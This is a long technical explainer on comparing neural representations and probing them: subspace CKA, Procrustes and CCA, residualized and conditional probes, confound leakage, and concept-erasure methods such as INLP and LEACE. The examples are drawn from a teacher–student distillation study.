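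With *k* = 1, the formula becomes much simpler. Each model now gives every input a single score, so the projected matrices are just two columns of numbers, *x* and *y*:

CKA_sub = (*x*·*y*)² / ((*x*·*x*)(*y*·*y*)) = *r*²

This is the square of the ordinary correlation *r* between the two models' scores. In the study by Okatan and colleagues, a student that started from the teacher's weights had a subspace CKA of 0.63, so its scores correlated with the teacher's at about 0.79. A student with a fresh initialization had a subspace CKA of 0.24, or a correlation of about 0.49. The difference is clear, but 0.49 is still a moderate correlation, which is easy to miss when reading only the squared value.

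The correlation *r* is also more informative than subspace CKA, which squares it and so loses the sign. If a student's scores were the teacher's with every sign reversed, *r* would be −1 but subspace CKA would be 1. A probe that got every trait label right on the teacher would then get every one wrong on the student.

Subspace CKA also doesn't measure how strongly a model represents the trait. A student with activations [3*t*, 0.01*s*] has a subspace CKA of 1 with model A, although its trait signal is 100 times weaker. A researcher who wants to know whether a trait has faded should also report the variance along the direction.

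Sampling error is easy to estimate for a correlation. With 1,000 independent inputs and roughly normal scores, the 95% interval around a subspace CKA of 0.24 runs from about 0.20 to 0.29. That sample size would be enough to distinguish 0.24 from 0.63, but not from 0.21 or 0.25, the values for the two other freshly initialized students. The interval also assumes that the direction is known exactly.

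A more basic limitation is that the scores can agree for reasons unrelated to the trait label. If the label were the only thing the two models' scores had in common, *r* would equal the correlation between the teacher's scores and the label multiplied by the same correlation for the student. Linear probes identified the trait 72% of the time in Okatan and colleagues' teacher and 74% of the time in the student that started from its weights. If the scores are normally distributed within each class, these accuracies correspond to correlations with the label of about 0.50 and 0.53. Their product is 0.27, which gives a subspace CKA of only 0.07.

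The actual value was 0.63, so most of the agreement must come from differences between sentences with the same trait label. Those differences could be related to how the models compute the trait, or to something else that both models represent along the same direction. Computing the correlation separately within each trait class would show how much of the agreement does not depend on the label.

### The same coordinates or the same content

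Okatan and colleagues use a shared basis, finding the direction in the teacher and applying it to both models. The alternative is to fit a separate probe to each model (an own basis), which can give the opposite result.

A third made-up model, C, has activations [*s*, 3*t*], which are model A's with the neurons swapped. Global CKA between A and C is 1, and a linear probe can read the trait perfectly from both. The trait direction in A is (0, 1), which selects the second neuron. In C, that neuron represents the task, so using A's direction for both models compares *s* with 3*t* and gives a subspace CKA of 0. A probe fitted to C would find the direction (1, 0), and comparing each model along its own direction gives a subspace CKA of 1.

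Rotating one model's activations leaves global CKA unchanged but changes subspace CKA computed with a shared basis, because the basis doesn't rotate with them. Fitting a new probe to the rotated activations corrects for this when the probe is a logistic regression with the standard penalty on squared weights, because its direction then rotates too.

Using a shared basis therefore tests whether two models have the same coordinates, while using each model's own basis tests whether they have the same content. The coordinates have to match for someone to reuse the teacher's probe on the student or remove the teacher's trait direction from the student, but not to find out whether the student has the trait.

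The difference matters most for networks with different seeds. *POUR* claims that such networks often learn representations that differ only by a rotation. If that were exactly true of a teacher and student, global CKA and own-basis CKA would both be 1, and shared-basis CKA could be anything from 0 to 1. A student with a new seed could therefore have a low shared-basis score either because it lacks the trait or because it encodes the trait in a different direction.

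Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, draw a related distinction between weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's, and strong alignment, where individual neurons match up after reordering and rescaling. They prove that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment if the task is hard enough to need every neuron in the first layer. But strong alignment doesn't guarantee a high shared-basis score, since models A and C are strongly aligned and score 0.

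Using each model's own basis has a different risk. Both probes are fitted to the same labels, so comparing them on the inputs used for fitting will make their scores partly agree even if neither model represents the trait. For two unrelated random representations with 128 neurons each, least-squares probes fitted to the same labels on 200 inputs would have an own-basis CKA of about 0.41 on those inputs. The comparison therefore needs inputs that neither probe was fitted on.

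A shared basis can also give a score that is too high. In models A and B, the correct trait direction (0, 1) gives the scores *s* and *ts*, which are uncorrelated, so subspace CKA is 0. Now suppose that the probe's direction is slightly off and comes out as (0.3, 0.954), which is tilted about 17 degrees toward the task. The scores become:

- A: 0.9*t* + 0.954*s*
- B: 0.9*t* + 0.954*ts*

The shared task part contributes 0.81 to each score's variance of 1.72. The correlation is 0.81/1.72 = 0.47, and subspace CKA is 0.22, even though the two scores share only the task. The small tilt has a large effect because the task column is three times as large as the trait column. Unbalanced labels or sampling error could easily tilt a probe by that much.

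The result is close to the scores of 0.21 to 0.25 that Okatan and colleagues report for students with fresh initializations. It shows that scores of this size can occur without any shared trait, but it doesn't show that their direction was tilted.

A useful control is to project both models onto random directions and compute CKA there. For A and B, a random shared direction gives 0.66 on average, because most directions pick up some of the task, so a score of 0.63 along a trait direction would be unremarkable in these two models. Okatan and colleagues don't report this control. Park and colleagues, who compared two subspaces within a single language model, used random subspaces as a baseline, and these scored up to about 0.2. The right baseline depends on the models and the comparison.

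### Principal angles, Procrustes alignment and CCA

Principal angles compare two subspaces without using any inputs. If *U* and *V* are bases with perpendicular columns of length 1, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of *U*ᵀ*V*. If each subspace is a single direction, there is only one angle. The comparison makes sense only if both subspaces use the same coordinates, as when they come from two probes on one model, or from a model before and after further training. The trait directions of A and C are 90 degrees apart, although the two models contain identical information.

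Perpendicular directions can also give similar scores within a single model, if its neurons are correlated. Two neurons lie along perpendicular axes, but if their correlation is 0.8, the CKA between them is 0.64. Park and colleagues found subspaces almost 90 degrees apart whose CKA was still between 0.4 and 0.8. Subspace CKA measures whether two probes' outputs agree on actual inputs, whereas principal angles only compare the weights they use.

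Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that best maps one model's activations *X* onto the other's activations *Y*, by minimizing ‖*Y* − *XQ*‖. If the singular value decomposition of *X*ᵀ*Y* is *L*Σ*R*ᵀ, then *Q* = *LR*ᵀ. A researcher can use *Q* to restore a shared basis by rotating the student's activations into the teacher's coordinates before projecting. For C, *Q* swaps the two neurons back, and the teacher's direction then gives a score of 1.

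In 128 dimensions, the rotation has 8,128 adjustable parameters, so the researcher should fit it on separate inputs. Large directions influence the fit most, which could leave a faint trait poorly aligned.

Procrustes alignment also provides a similarity score. Cloos and colleagues use angular Procrustes, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match. It uses the sum of the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*, whereas CKA uses the sum of their squares, so small components count for more in angular Procrustes. When Cloos and colleagues adjusted data to reach chosen combinations of scores for one brain recording, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed high CKA, but not the reverse.

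Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores variance altogether. It finds a weighted sum of neurons in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations. Models A and B have one perfect correlation, for the task, and one of zero, so the average is 0.5.

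| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Global CKA | 0.988 | 1 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.71 | 1 |
| Average squared canonical correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Subspace CKA, A's trait direction for both | 0 | 0 |
| Subspace CKA, own trait directions | B has none | 1 |
| Angle between trait directions | B has none | 90° |

CCA gives the small trait column as much weight as the large task column, so it looks like the best overall measure for finding a faint trait in this example. In real networks, however, it gives the same weight to every small direction that contains only noise. When there are at least as many neurons as inputs, CCA can match any two representations perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with CCA's invariances has this problem.

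Using more inputs reduces chance correlation, but slowly. With 128 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated random representations is still about 0.67. Okatan and colleagues list the largest canonical correlation among their metrics but don't report it in their results tables. It would be weak evidence about the trait anyway, because their students matched the teacher's task answers on every validation sentence, and the task alone could make the largest correlation very high.

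Kornblith and colleagues tested how well these measures match the layers of networks trained from different seeds. For image networks with ten layers, linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while the best variant of CCA did so only 15.1% of the time. The gap disappeared for Transformers, such as BERT. In one comparison, CCA was correct 87.8% of the time and linear CKA 78.6%. So CKA's advantage over CCA may not apply to models like BERT-tiny.

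To avoid the noise, singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the largest principal components, often enough to explain 99% of the variance. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that this step can change which subspace the measure compares. The step can also remove the trait. In the made-up tweet classifier, sentiment is ±10 and dialect is ±1, so sentiment explains just over 99% of the variance. SVCCA would drop the dialect column and give a perfect score to two models that share only sentiment.

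## How does a residualized probe separate trait information from task information?

A residualized probe tests whether a representation contains information about the trait beyond what the task outputs predict. Several procedures fit this description, and they can give different results for the same network.

### What the subtraction does

Brain researchers need the same correction when a classifier may be using the wrong information. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) give the example of predicting gender from brain scans. The space inside men's skulls is about 15% larger on average than inside women's, so an accurate classifier may be relying only on brain size. They call brain size a confound, meaning a variable that isn't of interest but correlates with the target and is encoded in the data. The confound depends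 on the research question, so a researcher studying brain size could treat gender as the confound.

The task is the confound for a trait probe. Suppose the task label *t* and the trait label *s* are each +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest, and they agree for 70% of inputs. Their correlation is then 0.4. If a representation contains only *t*, a probe can still predict *s* with 70% accuracy by guessing that it equals *t*. Leakage τ is then 0.20, even though the network encodes only the task.

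The correction is to regress each neuron's activations on *t* and keep only the residuals, the part that the regression doesn't explain. If the only neuron contains *t*, the residual is zero for every input, so the probe can't recover the trait and τ_resid is 0. If the representation is [*t*, *s*], the first column again becomes zero and the second becomes *s* − 0.4*t*. This is 0.6 or 1.4 when the trait is +1 and −0.6 or −1.4 when it is −1. Its sign still matches the trait for every input, so τ and τ_resid are both 0.50.

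The subtraction can also remove some trait information. Suppose a single neuron contains *s* plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. A probe on the raw activations is right 84% of the time. After the regression, the signal is weaker for the 70% of inputs whose labels agree, and accuracy falls to 78%. The neuron never represented the task separately, but the regression attributes everything the two labels share to the task. τ_resid therefore measures the trait information that the representation adds to the task outputs, which can be less than all the trait information it contains.

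### Features, label or both

Let *Z* be the matrix of representations and *C* a matrix with one row per input, containing the task outputs and a column of ones. The least-squares coefficients are *C*⁺*Z*, where *C*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *C*, and the residualized features are *Z* − *CC*⁺*Z*. A researcher can residualize the trait label instead, or both the features and the label. Brain-imaging studies differ in which they choose. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* tests correcting the brain data with and without also correcting the target, while *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition* regresses confounds out of both.

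The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains how these choices are related when the probe is an ordinary linear regression. Write *M* = *I* − *CC*⁺ for the matrix that turns any column into its residuals. If a regression predicts *s* from *C* and *Z* together, its coefficients for *Z* are:

(*Z*ᵀ*MZ*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀ*Ms*

Regressing the residualized label *Ms* on the residualized features *MZ* gives the same coefficients, because *M* is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Regressing the original label on the residualized features also gives these coefficients, for the same reason. Residualizing only the label gives (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀ*Ms*, which is generally different.

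A neuron with activation 3*t* + *s* shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the share of the label's variance that a linear regression explains under each version when the labels agree 70% of the time.

| Representation | Features residualized | Label residualized | Both residualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| [*t*] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [*t*, *s*] | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| [3*t* + *s*] | 0.84 | 0.07 | 1 |

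All three versions correctly give zero when the representation contains only the task. But residualizing only the label almost misses the trait in the third representation, because the probe must predict a label that has no task information from a neuron that contains mostly task information. Residualizing the features removes the 3*t* and lets the probe detect the trait. The score of 0.84 in the first column is the share of the trait label's variance that the task can't explain, not a failure of the probe.

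Residualizing turns the class label into a number such as 0.6. A researcher who wants to measure accuracy might convert that number back into one of two classes by its sign, but this undoes the correction. If the trait is coded as 0 or 1 and the regression predicts a value *p* between 0 and 1, the residual is 1 − *p* for one class and −*p* for the other, so its sign always gives the original class.

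The theorem holds exactly only for unpenalized least squares. Most trait probes are logistic regressions, so the versions may differ even where they would agree under least squares.

### Giving the task outputs to the probe

The alternative to subtracting the task is to let the probe use it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline *B* alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then take the difference in performance:

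Perf([*B*; *Z*]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

The zeros in the second term only keep the two inputs the same length. For a trait probe, *B* would be the task outputs. In the example above, the baseline probe gets 70%. Adding a representation that contains only *t* leaves it at 70%, and adding one that contains *s* raises it to 100%. This 30-point gain is the largest possible here, while τ_resid reaches 0.50 for the same representation, so the two measures aren't on the same scale.

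An older method compares separate probes on *Z* and *B*. Hewitt and colleagues object that this penalizes a representation for lacking information the baseline already supplies. They compared this method with conditional probing on ELMo, a language model with one layer that represents words without context and two that use context. The older method found 0.20 bits of extra information about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing found 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the drop measured by the older method was in information that the word alone already supplied.

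Residualized probes are scored in bits rather than accuracy, which can matter when a trait is faint. Suppose that the task outputs predict the trait correctly 70% of the time, and that the representation supplies a second clue that is right 65% of the time, with independent errors. When the clues disagree, the best guess is to follow the task outputs, so accuracy stays at 70%, and a researcher using only accuracy would conclude that the representation adds nothing. But the second clue lets the probe be more confident when the clues agree and less confident when they don't, which is worth about 0.06 bits.

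Conditional probing explicitly measures the information that a particular family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract, so a different family may give a different result.

### What the seed study describes

Okatan and colleagues define τ_resid as probe accuracy after "regressing out predictability from teacher public logits", which are the teacher's raw scores for the openly trained task. The definition doesn't make clear whether they residualized the features, as "accuracy" suggests by implying a binary label, or the label itself, as "predictability" suggests. Because of the sign problem, the correction would have done nothing if they residualized the label and then converted it back into two classes. They also don't say whether the regression was linear or which sentences they used to fit it.

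Their main evidence that the residualization worked is that τ and τ_resid never differ by more than 0.003. But they designed the trait label to be uncorrelated with the task label. With independent labels, a representation containing only *t* gives 0 for both measures, and one containing *t* and *s* gives 0.50 for both. The two would also agree if a bug had skipped the subtraction. Their agreement does support a narrower claim, that the task outputs don't explain the probe's accuracy, provided the code matches the description.

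The rule that independent labels give equal values has an exception. If a single neuron contains 3*t* + *s*, a logistic probe is at chance before the subtraction and perfect after it. This is unlikely to matter for these students, because each student computes its task scores as weighted sums of the same activations that the probe reads, so the probe can subtract the task information itself.

A real test requires labels with a known correlation. The researcher could select sentences so that the two labels agree 70% of the time, then run the whole procedure on the teacher's public logits as if they were a student's representation. The ordinary probe should score well above chance and the residualized probe at chance.

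Using the teacher's logits as the confound could also remove the transferred trait along with the task information, because a student with fresh weights learns about its teacher only through those logits. This would happen if a linear regression could detect the trait in the logits. The nearly unchanged scores suggest that it did not happen here, but it could in a study where the trait affects the outputs more strongly.

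### Fitting the regression on all the data

Researchers usually test a probe by cross-validation. They split the inputs into several parts (folds), train the probe on all but one, and test it on the one left out. When Snoek and colleagues residualized the whole dataset once before splitting it, their classifier performed worse than expected, and in some cases significantly worse than chance.

A classifier trained on residuals can do worse than guessing. In the extreme case, the task and trait labels are identical, so regressing out the task subtracts each trait class's average. Suppose each class has two inputs, with residuals of +1 and −1 on a single neuron, and we hold out one input per class for testing. If the training input is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, the probe learns that higher values mean the first class. The held-out inputs are then −1 for the first class and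 +1 for the second, so it gets both wrong. The opposite split fails in the same way. In the other two splits, the training inputs are equal and the probe can only guess, so average accuracy across the four splits is 25%.

The regression forces the class averages to be equal over the whole dataset, so any difference between the classes in the training data must be balanced by an opposite difference in the test data. Features in real data correlate slightly with the target by chance, and Snoek and colleagues found that the spread of these correlations predicted the below-chance results. Regressing on all the data can make this spread narrower than it would be by chance.

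The solution is to estimate the regression coefficients on the training folds only, then apply them unchanged to the test fold. When Snoek and colleagues did this, the negative bias disappeared in both the simulations and the brain scans. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* also advises against correcting training and test data together. Later brain studies have adopted the practice, including *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. That study also standardizes the confounds using only the training data.

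Discarding inputs until the labels are balanced would avoid regression, but it can introduce the opposite bias. In the gender study, it made the classifier look too good because it tended to remove people who were hard to classify. Brain size is continuous, so there are many ways to choose whom to remove. With two-valued labels, a researcher can discard inputs at random within each combination of task and trait, which shouldn't favour inputs that are easy to classify. However, balancing labels that agree 70% of the time means discarding 40% of the inputs.

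### How subtraction can add information

With nonlinear probes, removing a confound can make it easier to read. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Confound-leakage* by using the target itself as the confound, so successful removal should have left little or nothing to predict. They trained a small decision tree to predict which bank customers would take up a savings product. Its score rose from 0.75 before the removal to 0.98 after, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals.

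One cause is features that take only a few values. Suppose a neuron is either off (0) or on (1), and is on for 50% of inputs in one task class and 51% in the other. Subtracting the class averages leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the first class, and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second, so each value now identifies its task class. If the task correlates with the trait, a decision tree can use these small differences to predict the trait. A linear probe can't, because values from the two classes alternate along the number line. Activations are usually continuous, but neurons that are often exactly zero could cause a similar problem.

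Hamdan and colleagues repeated the test on ten public datasets. Removing the target improved decision trees on eight of them and small neural networks on seven. Weaker confounds also led to apparent leakage in five of the ten. In a medical example, they predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from recordings of 126 people's speech. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised the result from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score raised it to 0.91, and it was still 0.84 after they shuffled the speech features, which should have made the features useless.

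Hamdan and colleagues also recommend shuffling as a check for leakage. The researcher shuffles each feature across inputs, repeats the whole procedure, and suspects leakage if the score stays above chance. This check doesn't catch every case, and they know of no method that can rule leakage out. A score that rises after the correction is another warning sign. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports such a rise in its own results and attributes it to leakage. However, a rise doesn't prove leakage, because the neuron containing 3*t* + *s* produces a genuine rise.

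Okatan and colleagues used logistic regression, which this problem probably doesn't affect. They suggest nonlinear probes for future work, and those would need the shuffling check.

### Task information that a linear regression misses

Regressing out a task output linearly removes only the variation that is linearly predictable from it. Suppose a task output *c* takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. Its sign gives the predicted class and its size gives the model's confidence. The trait is +1 when confidence is high and −1 when it is low. A neuron whose activation is *c*² has the value 4 for confident answers and 1 for the others. This activation has no linear correlation with *c*, so regressing out *c* doesn't change its variation. A linear probe then predicts the trait perfectly and τ_resid is 0.50, even though the task output fully determines the trait.

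Linear conditional probing has the same flaw. Given *c* alone, the baseline probe is at chance, and adding *c*² makes it perfect. To fix either method, researchers can add inputs to the regression or the baseline, such as squares of the logits or the softmax probabilities. They can also use a flexible regression, as long as they fit it on separate inputs so that it doesn't explain noise.

Comparing the results with and without these extra terms shows whether they matter. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* did a similar check for its correction to CKA. Adding higher powers of the input similarities barely improved the fit, although it helped slightly in the deepest layers. That result doesn't apply to logits, where confidence may well have a curved relationship with the activations.

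### What to compare the accuracy with

Residualization controls only for the task. A probe can still score well because one class is more common, the inputs are easy to tell apart, or the probe memorizes.

Leakage (τ) is the probe's accuracy minus 0.5, which assumes balanced classes. If 60% of the inputs have the trait, always guessing "yes" gives a τ of 0.10 without using the representation. The researcher should instead subtract the frequency of the larger class, or average the accuracies for the two classes before subtracting 0.5.

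An untrained network with the same architecture gives another baseline. Random weights can preserve a lot of information about the input, as Alain and Bengio found when they probed an untrained digit network. For a student that starts from random weights, the natural baseline is the same student before distillation. If a probe can already decode the trait from that network, that part of the leakage didn't come from the teacher.

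Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a *control task* to test how much a probe can memorize. They probed ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by memorizing each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

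A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more complex probe was hardly more accurate on real tags but much better at memorizing random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to limit complexity by randomly switching off units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

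Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first contextual layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

The control-task method assumes that success on random labels reflects the probe and not the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. If a representation identifies each word, it contains the information needed to look up that word's random tag, so a low selectivity score could reflect either the probe or the representation.

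The private label in the seed study resembles a control task. Okatan and colleagues compute it partly by applying a hash, a function that scrambles its input arbitrarily, to two words in each sentence. A probe that can identify the words may memorize some of these labels. A suitable control would label the same sentences with a different hash that no model was trained on. The difference between the probe's accuracies on the two sets of labels would show how much of its accuracy is specific to the trait. They don't report this control, results for an untrained student, or the class frequencies.

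Probes trained on shuffled labels can serve as a control instead of residualization. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different positions in a language model's written reasoning, to predict which ones would help the model answer correctly if inserted while it answered directly. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper trained a second set of probes after shuffling the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but destroys any other. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts. The average gap was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

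The equivalent control for a trait shuffles the trait labels among inputs with the same task label. In the example with 70% agreement, a probe on [*t*] would get 70% with either the real or the shuffled labels. A probe on [*t*, *s*] would get 100% with the real labels and about 70% with the shuffled ones. This control doesn't use regression, so it also accounts for nonlinear uses of the task label. It doesn't cover finer task information, such as the teacher's confidence, unless the researcher also groups inputs by that information.

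### Removing the task before computing CKA

The same subtraction can correct a similarity score. In the earlier example, a trait direction tilted toward the task gave models A and B a subspace CKA of 0.22. Regressing *t* out of both models leaves scores of 0.954*s* and 0.954*ts*, which are uncorrelated, so subspace CKA falls to 0. Global CKA also falls, from 0.988 to 0, because the models shared only the task information.

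*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* residualizes the tables of similarities between inputs that CKA compares. It subtracts a multiple of the raw inputs' table, *K*₀, from a model's table, *K*, to get *K* − α*K*₀, choosing α to minimize the sum of the squared entries. It then removes the negative eigenvalues, because CKA needs a valid similarity table, and computes CKA from the result.

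The paper illustrates this with the first layer of image networks. Two networks scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on other images. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72. In a larger test, the researchers checked whether 50 pairs of separately trained networks scored higher than pairs of random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 pairs, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the random networks were made. In the last four blocks, both measures failed almost completely.

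When the confounds are known variables, regressing them out of the activations themselves is more direct. *MiniWAM* (Chen, Bai et al., 2026) did this in a study of robot control. It compared two vision models' representations of the same robot movements before and after an encoder compressed those representations. The encoder was trained to keep information relevant to the robot's actions. For the main camera, global CKA between the two models was 0.888 before compression and 0.889 after, so the encoder seemed to make no difference.

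They then predicted every feature from the robot's task, its progress through the task and the current camera image, and computed CKA on the residuals. The scores were 0.109 before compression and 0.379 after it. Most of the original agreement had come from the task and the scene, which had hidden this difference between the two stages. Random encoders with the same architecture scored 0.162, so compression alone accounts for little of the increase.

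Chen and colleagues kept all the data from each robot demonstration in the same fold and used only residuals from demonstrations that the regression had not been fitted to. They also used debiased CKA because the representations had more dimensions than there were inputs. They caution that the correction removes only linearly predictable structure. They analysed only one pair of trained encoders.

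The corresponding check for the seed study would be to regress the public logits out of both the teacher's and the student's activations, refit the trait direction on the teacher's residuals, and recompute subspace CKA. Okatan and colleagues residualized the probe but not the similarity scores. If the scores of 0.21 to 0.25 for students with fresh weights fell to nearly zero, the task would probably explain the similarity. If they didn't, the similarity could come from the trait or from something else the models share, such as information about which words are in the sentence.

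## How can one check that the trait lies in the subspace and that the model uses it?

Saying that a trait is located in a subspace can mean that a probe can read the trait from the subspace, that a probe can't read it from anywhere else, or that changing the subspace changes what the model does. The first can be true when the other two are false. Suppose two neurons both equal the trait label *s*, and later layers use only the second. A probe can read the trait perfectly from the first neuron, but it can do so equally well from the second, and deleting the first doesn't change the output.

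### Reading the trait from inside

To test whether the trait is readable from the subspace, the researcher projects the representations onto the subspace and measures a probe's accuracy on new inputs. This accuracy should be close to the accuracy on the full representation and well above the accuracy on random subspaces of the same size.

Zhou and colleagues ran this check on their probes for distance in photographs. They projected each image model's activations onto the probe's main directions, onto random directions, and onto what remained after removing the main directions. For DINOv2, the full probe's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 92% of pixels, and the main directions alone did nearly as well. Random directions and the remainder both scored below 18%.

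The low score for the remainder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues kept the original probe fixed, and removing the directions it weights most was bound to lower its score. A new probe trained on the remainder might have found the same information there. They also never passed the edited activations back through the image model, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses these directions.

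Random subspaces do much better with newly trained probes. In one test on BERT, a probe identified people's professions from a random subspace 53% of the time, compared with 75% from the full representation and 30% for always guessing the most common profession. An accuracy of 53% in a chosen subspace would therefore not show that it encodes profession better than a random one.

### Removing one direction after another

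To test whether the trait is also readable outside the subspace, the researcher removes the subspace and trains a new probe on what is left. Removing a single direction *w* replaces the representation *h* with *h* − *w*(*w*·*h*)/(*w*·*w*). For a probe whose weight vectors are the rows of *W*, the researcher multiplies *h* by:

*P* = *I* − *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹*W*

The old probe then gives the same output for every input, because *WP* = 0. But a new probe often still predicts the trait. In the earlier two-neuron example, where the trait affects only the first neuron, the best probe has weights (1, −0.8) and is right 80% of the time. After the researcher removes that direction, a new probe along (0.8, 1) is still right 59% of the time.

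*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the process. It trains a linear probe, removes its directions, trains another probe on the result, and stops when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class. Each round removes at least one dimension. In the two-neuron example, the second round removes the only direction left, which erases both neurons even though the second neuron had nothing to do with the trait.

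Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-associated and 7,500 most female-associated words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. INLP removes only information that linear probes can detect, and its stopping rule is an empirical check on particular data.

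Most of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the difference between the group averages, in a single projection. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less. In the two-neuron example, this projection leaves only the second neuron, and no probe can read the trait from it.

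### Removing the trait with one formula

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) finds the smallest edit that makes a trait linearly unreadable. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when, and only when, every class has the same average representation, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that logistic regression minimizes. Equal averages also mean that no neuron has any covariance with the label, so an edit only has to remove that covariance.

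Let μ be the average representation, Σₓ its covariance matrix, and Σₓ𝓏 the covariances between neurons and labels. If Σₓ has an inverse, the formula is:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − Σₓ^(1/2) Π Σₓ^(−1/2) (*x* − μ)

Multiplying by Σₓ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Π then keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, Σₓ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from *x*.

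For a two-class trait, this simplifies to:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *a* · [*w*·(*x* − μ)] / (*w*·*a*)

Here *a* contains each neuron's covariance with the label, and *w* = Σₓ⁻¹*a* is the least-squares probe. Haufe and colleagues call *w* the filter and *a* the pattern. LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much of the trait signal an input contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. This resembles residualizing the activations on the trait, except that the probe's estimate replaces the true label, so it also works on unlabelled inputs.

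In the two-neuron example, the centered activations (*x*₁, *x*₂) become (0.8*x*₂, *x*₂). The second neuron is unchanged, and the first keeps the noise it shares with the second. The average squared change is 0.61 if the classes are balanced, compared with 1.25 for setting the first neuron to its average.

The guarantee has several limits:

- **Data.** It is exact only for the data used to compute the averages and covariances. On new inputs, the class averages will usually differ a little.
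- **Accuracy.** *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear scores can still rank the classes differently when the averages are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 in one class, and in the other it is 1 for 90% of inputs and −9 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression finds nothing, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of inputs correctly if the classes are balanced.
- **Subgroups.** As Ravfogel and colleagues note, a probe may fail to predict gender across all professions but succeed among nurses. In the earlier made-up model B, whose second neuron is the product *ts* of the task and trait labels, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Within each task class, that neuron still gives the trait perfectly.
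- **Later layers.** A nonlinear layer can make the trait linearly readable again, as Fel and colleagues saw within two layers of their edit. *LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the formula at every layer in turn.

LEACE can also remove task information if the task and trait are correlated. If their labels agree for 70% of inputs, it turns [*t*, *s*] into [*t* − 0.4*s*, 0], which changes the task neuron. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE that keeps the representation's covariance with the task label.

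### Containment and disentanglement

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) combines the tests inside and outside a subspace and also applies them to a second property. *Retention* is a probe's accuracy on the trait inside the subspace, and *leakage*, a different quantity from τ, is its accuracy outside. A trait is well *contained* if retention is high and leakage is low. *Purity* is the error rate in predicting the second property from inside the subspace, and *interference* is the error rate in predicting it from outside. The subspace is *disentangled* from the second property if purity is high and interference is low.

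They find the subspace on one set of data, train the probes on another, and test them on a third. Their first experiment used BERT's summary vectors for short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. A probe on the full vector identified gender correctly 99.1% of the time, while always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.5% of the time.

| How they found the gender subspace | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside |
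|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Covariance with the label | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Random | 60.3% | 99.1% |

The subspace found by logistic regression passes the test inside the subspace but almost completely fails the test outside it. For two classes, covariance with the label gives the difference between the class means, which does far better on the outside test.

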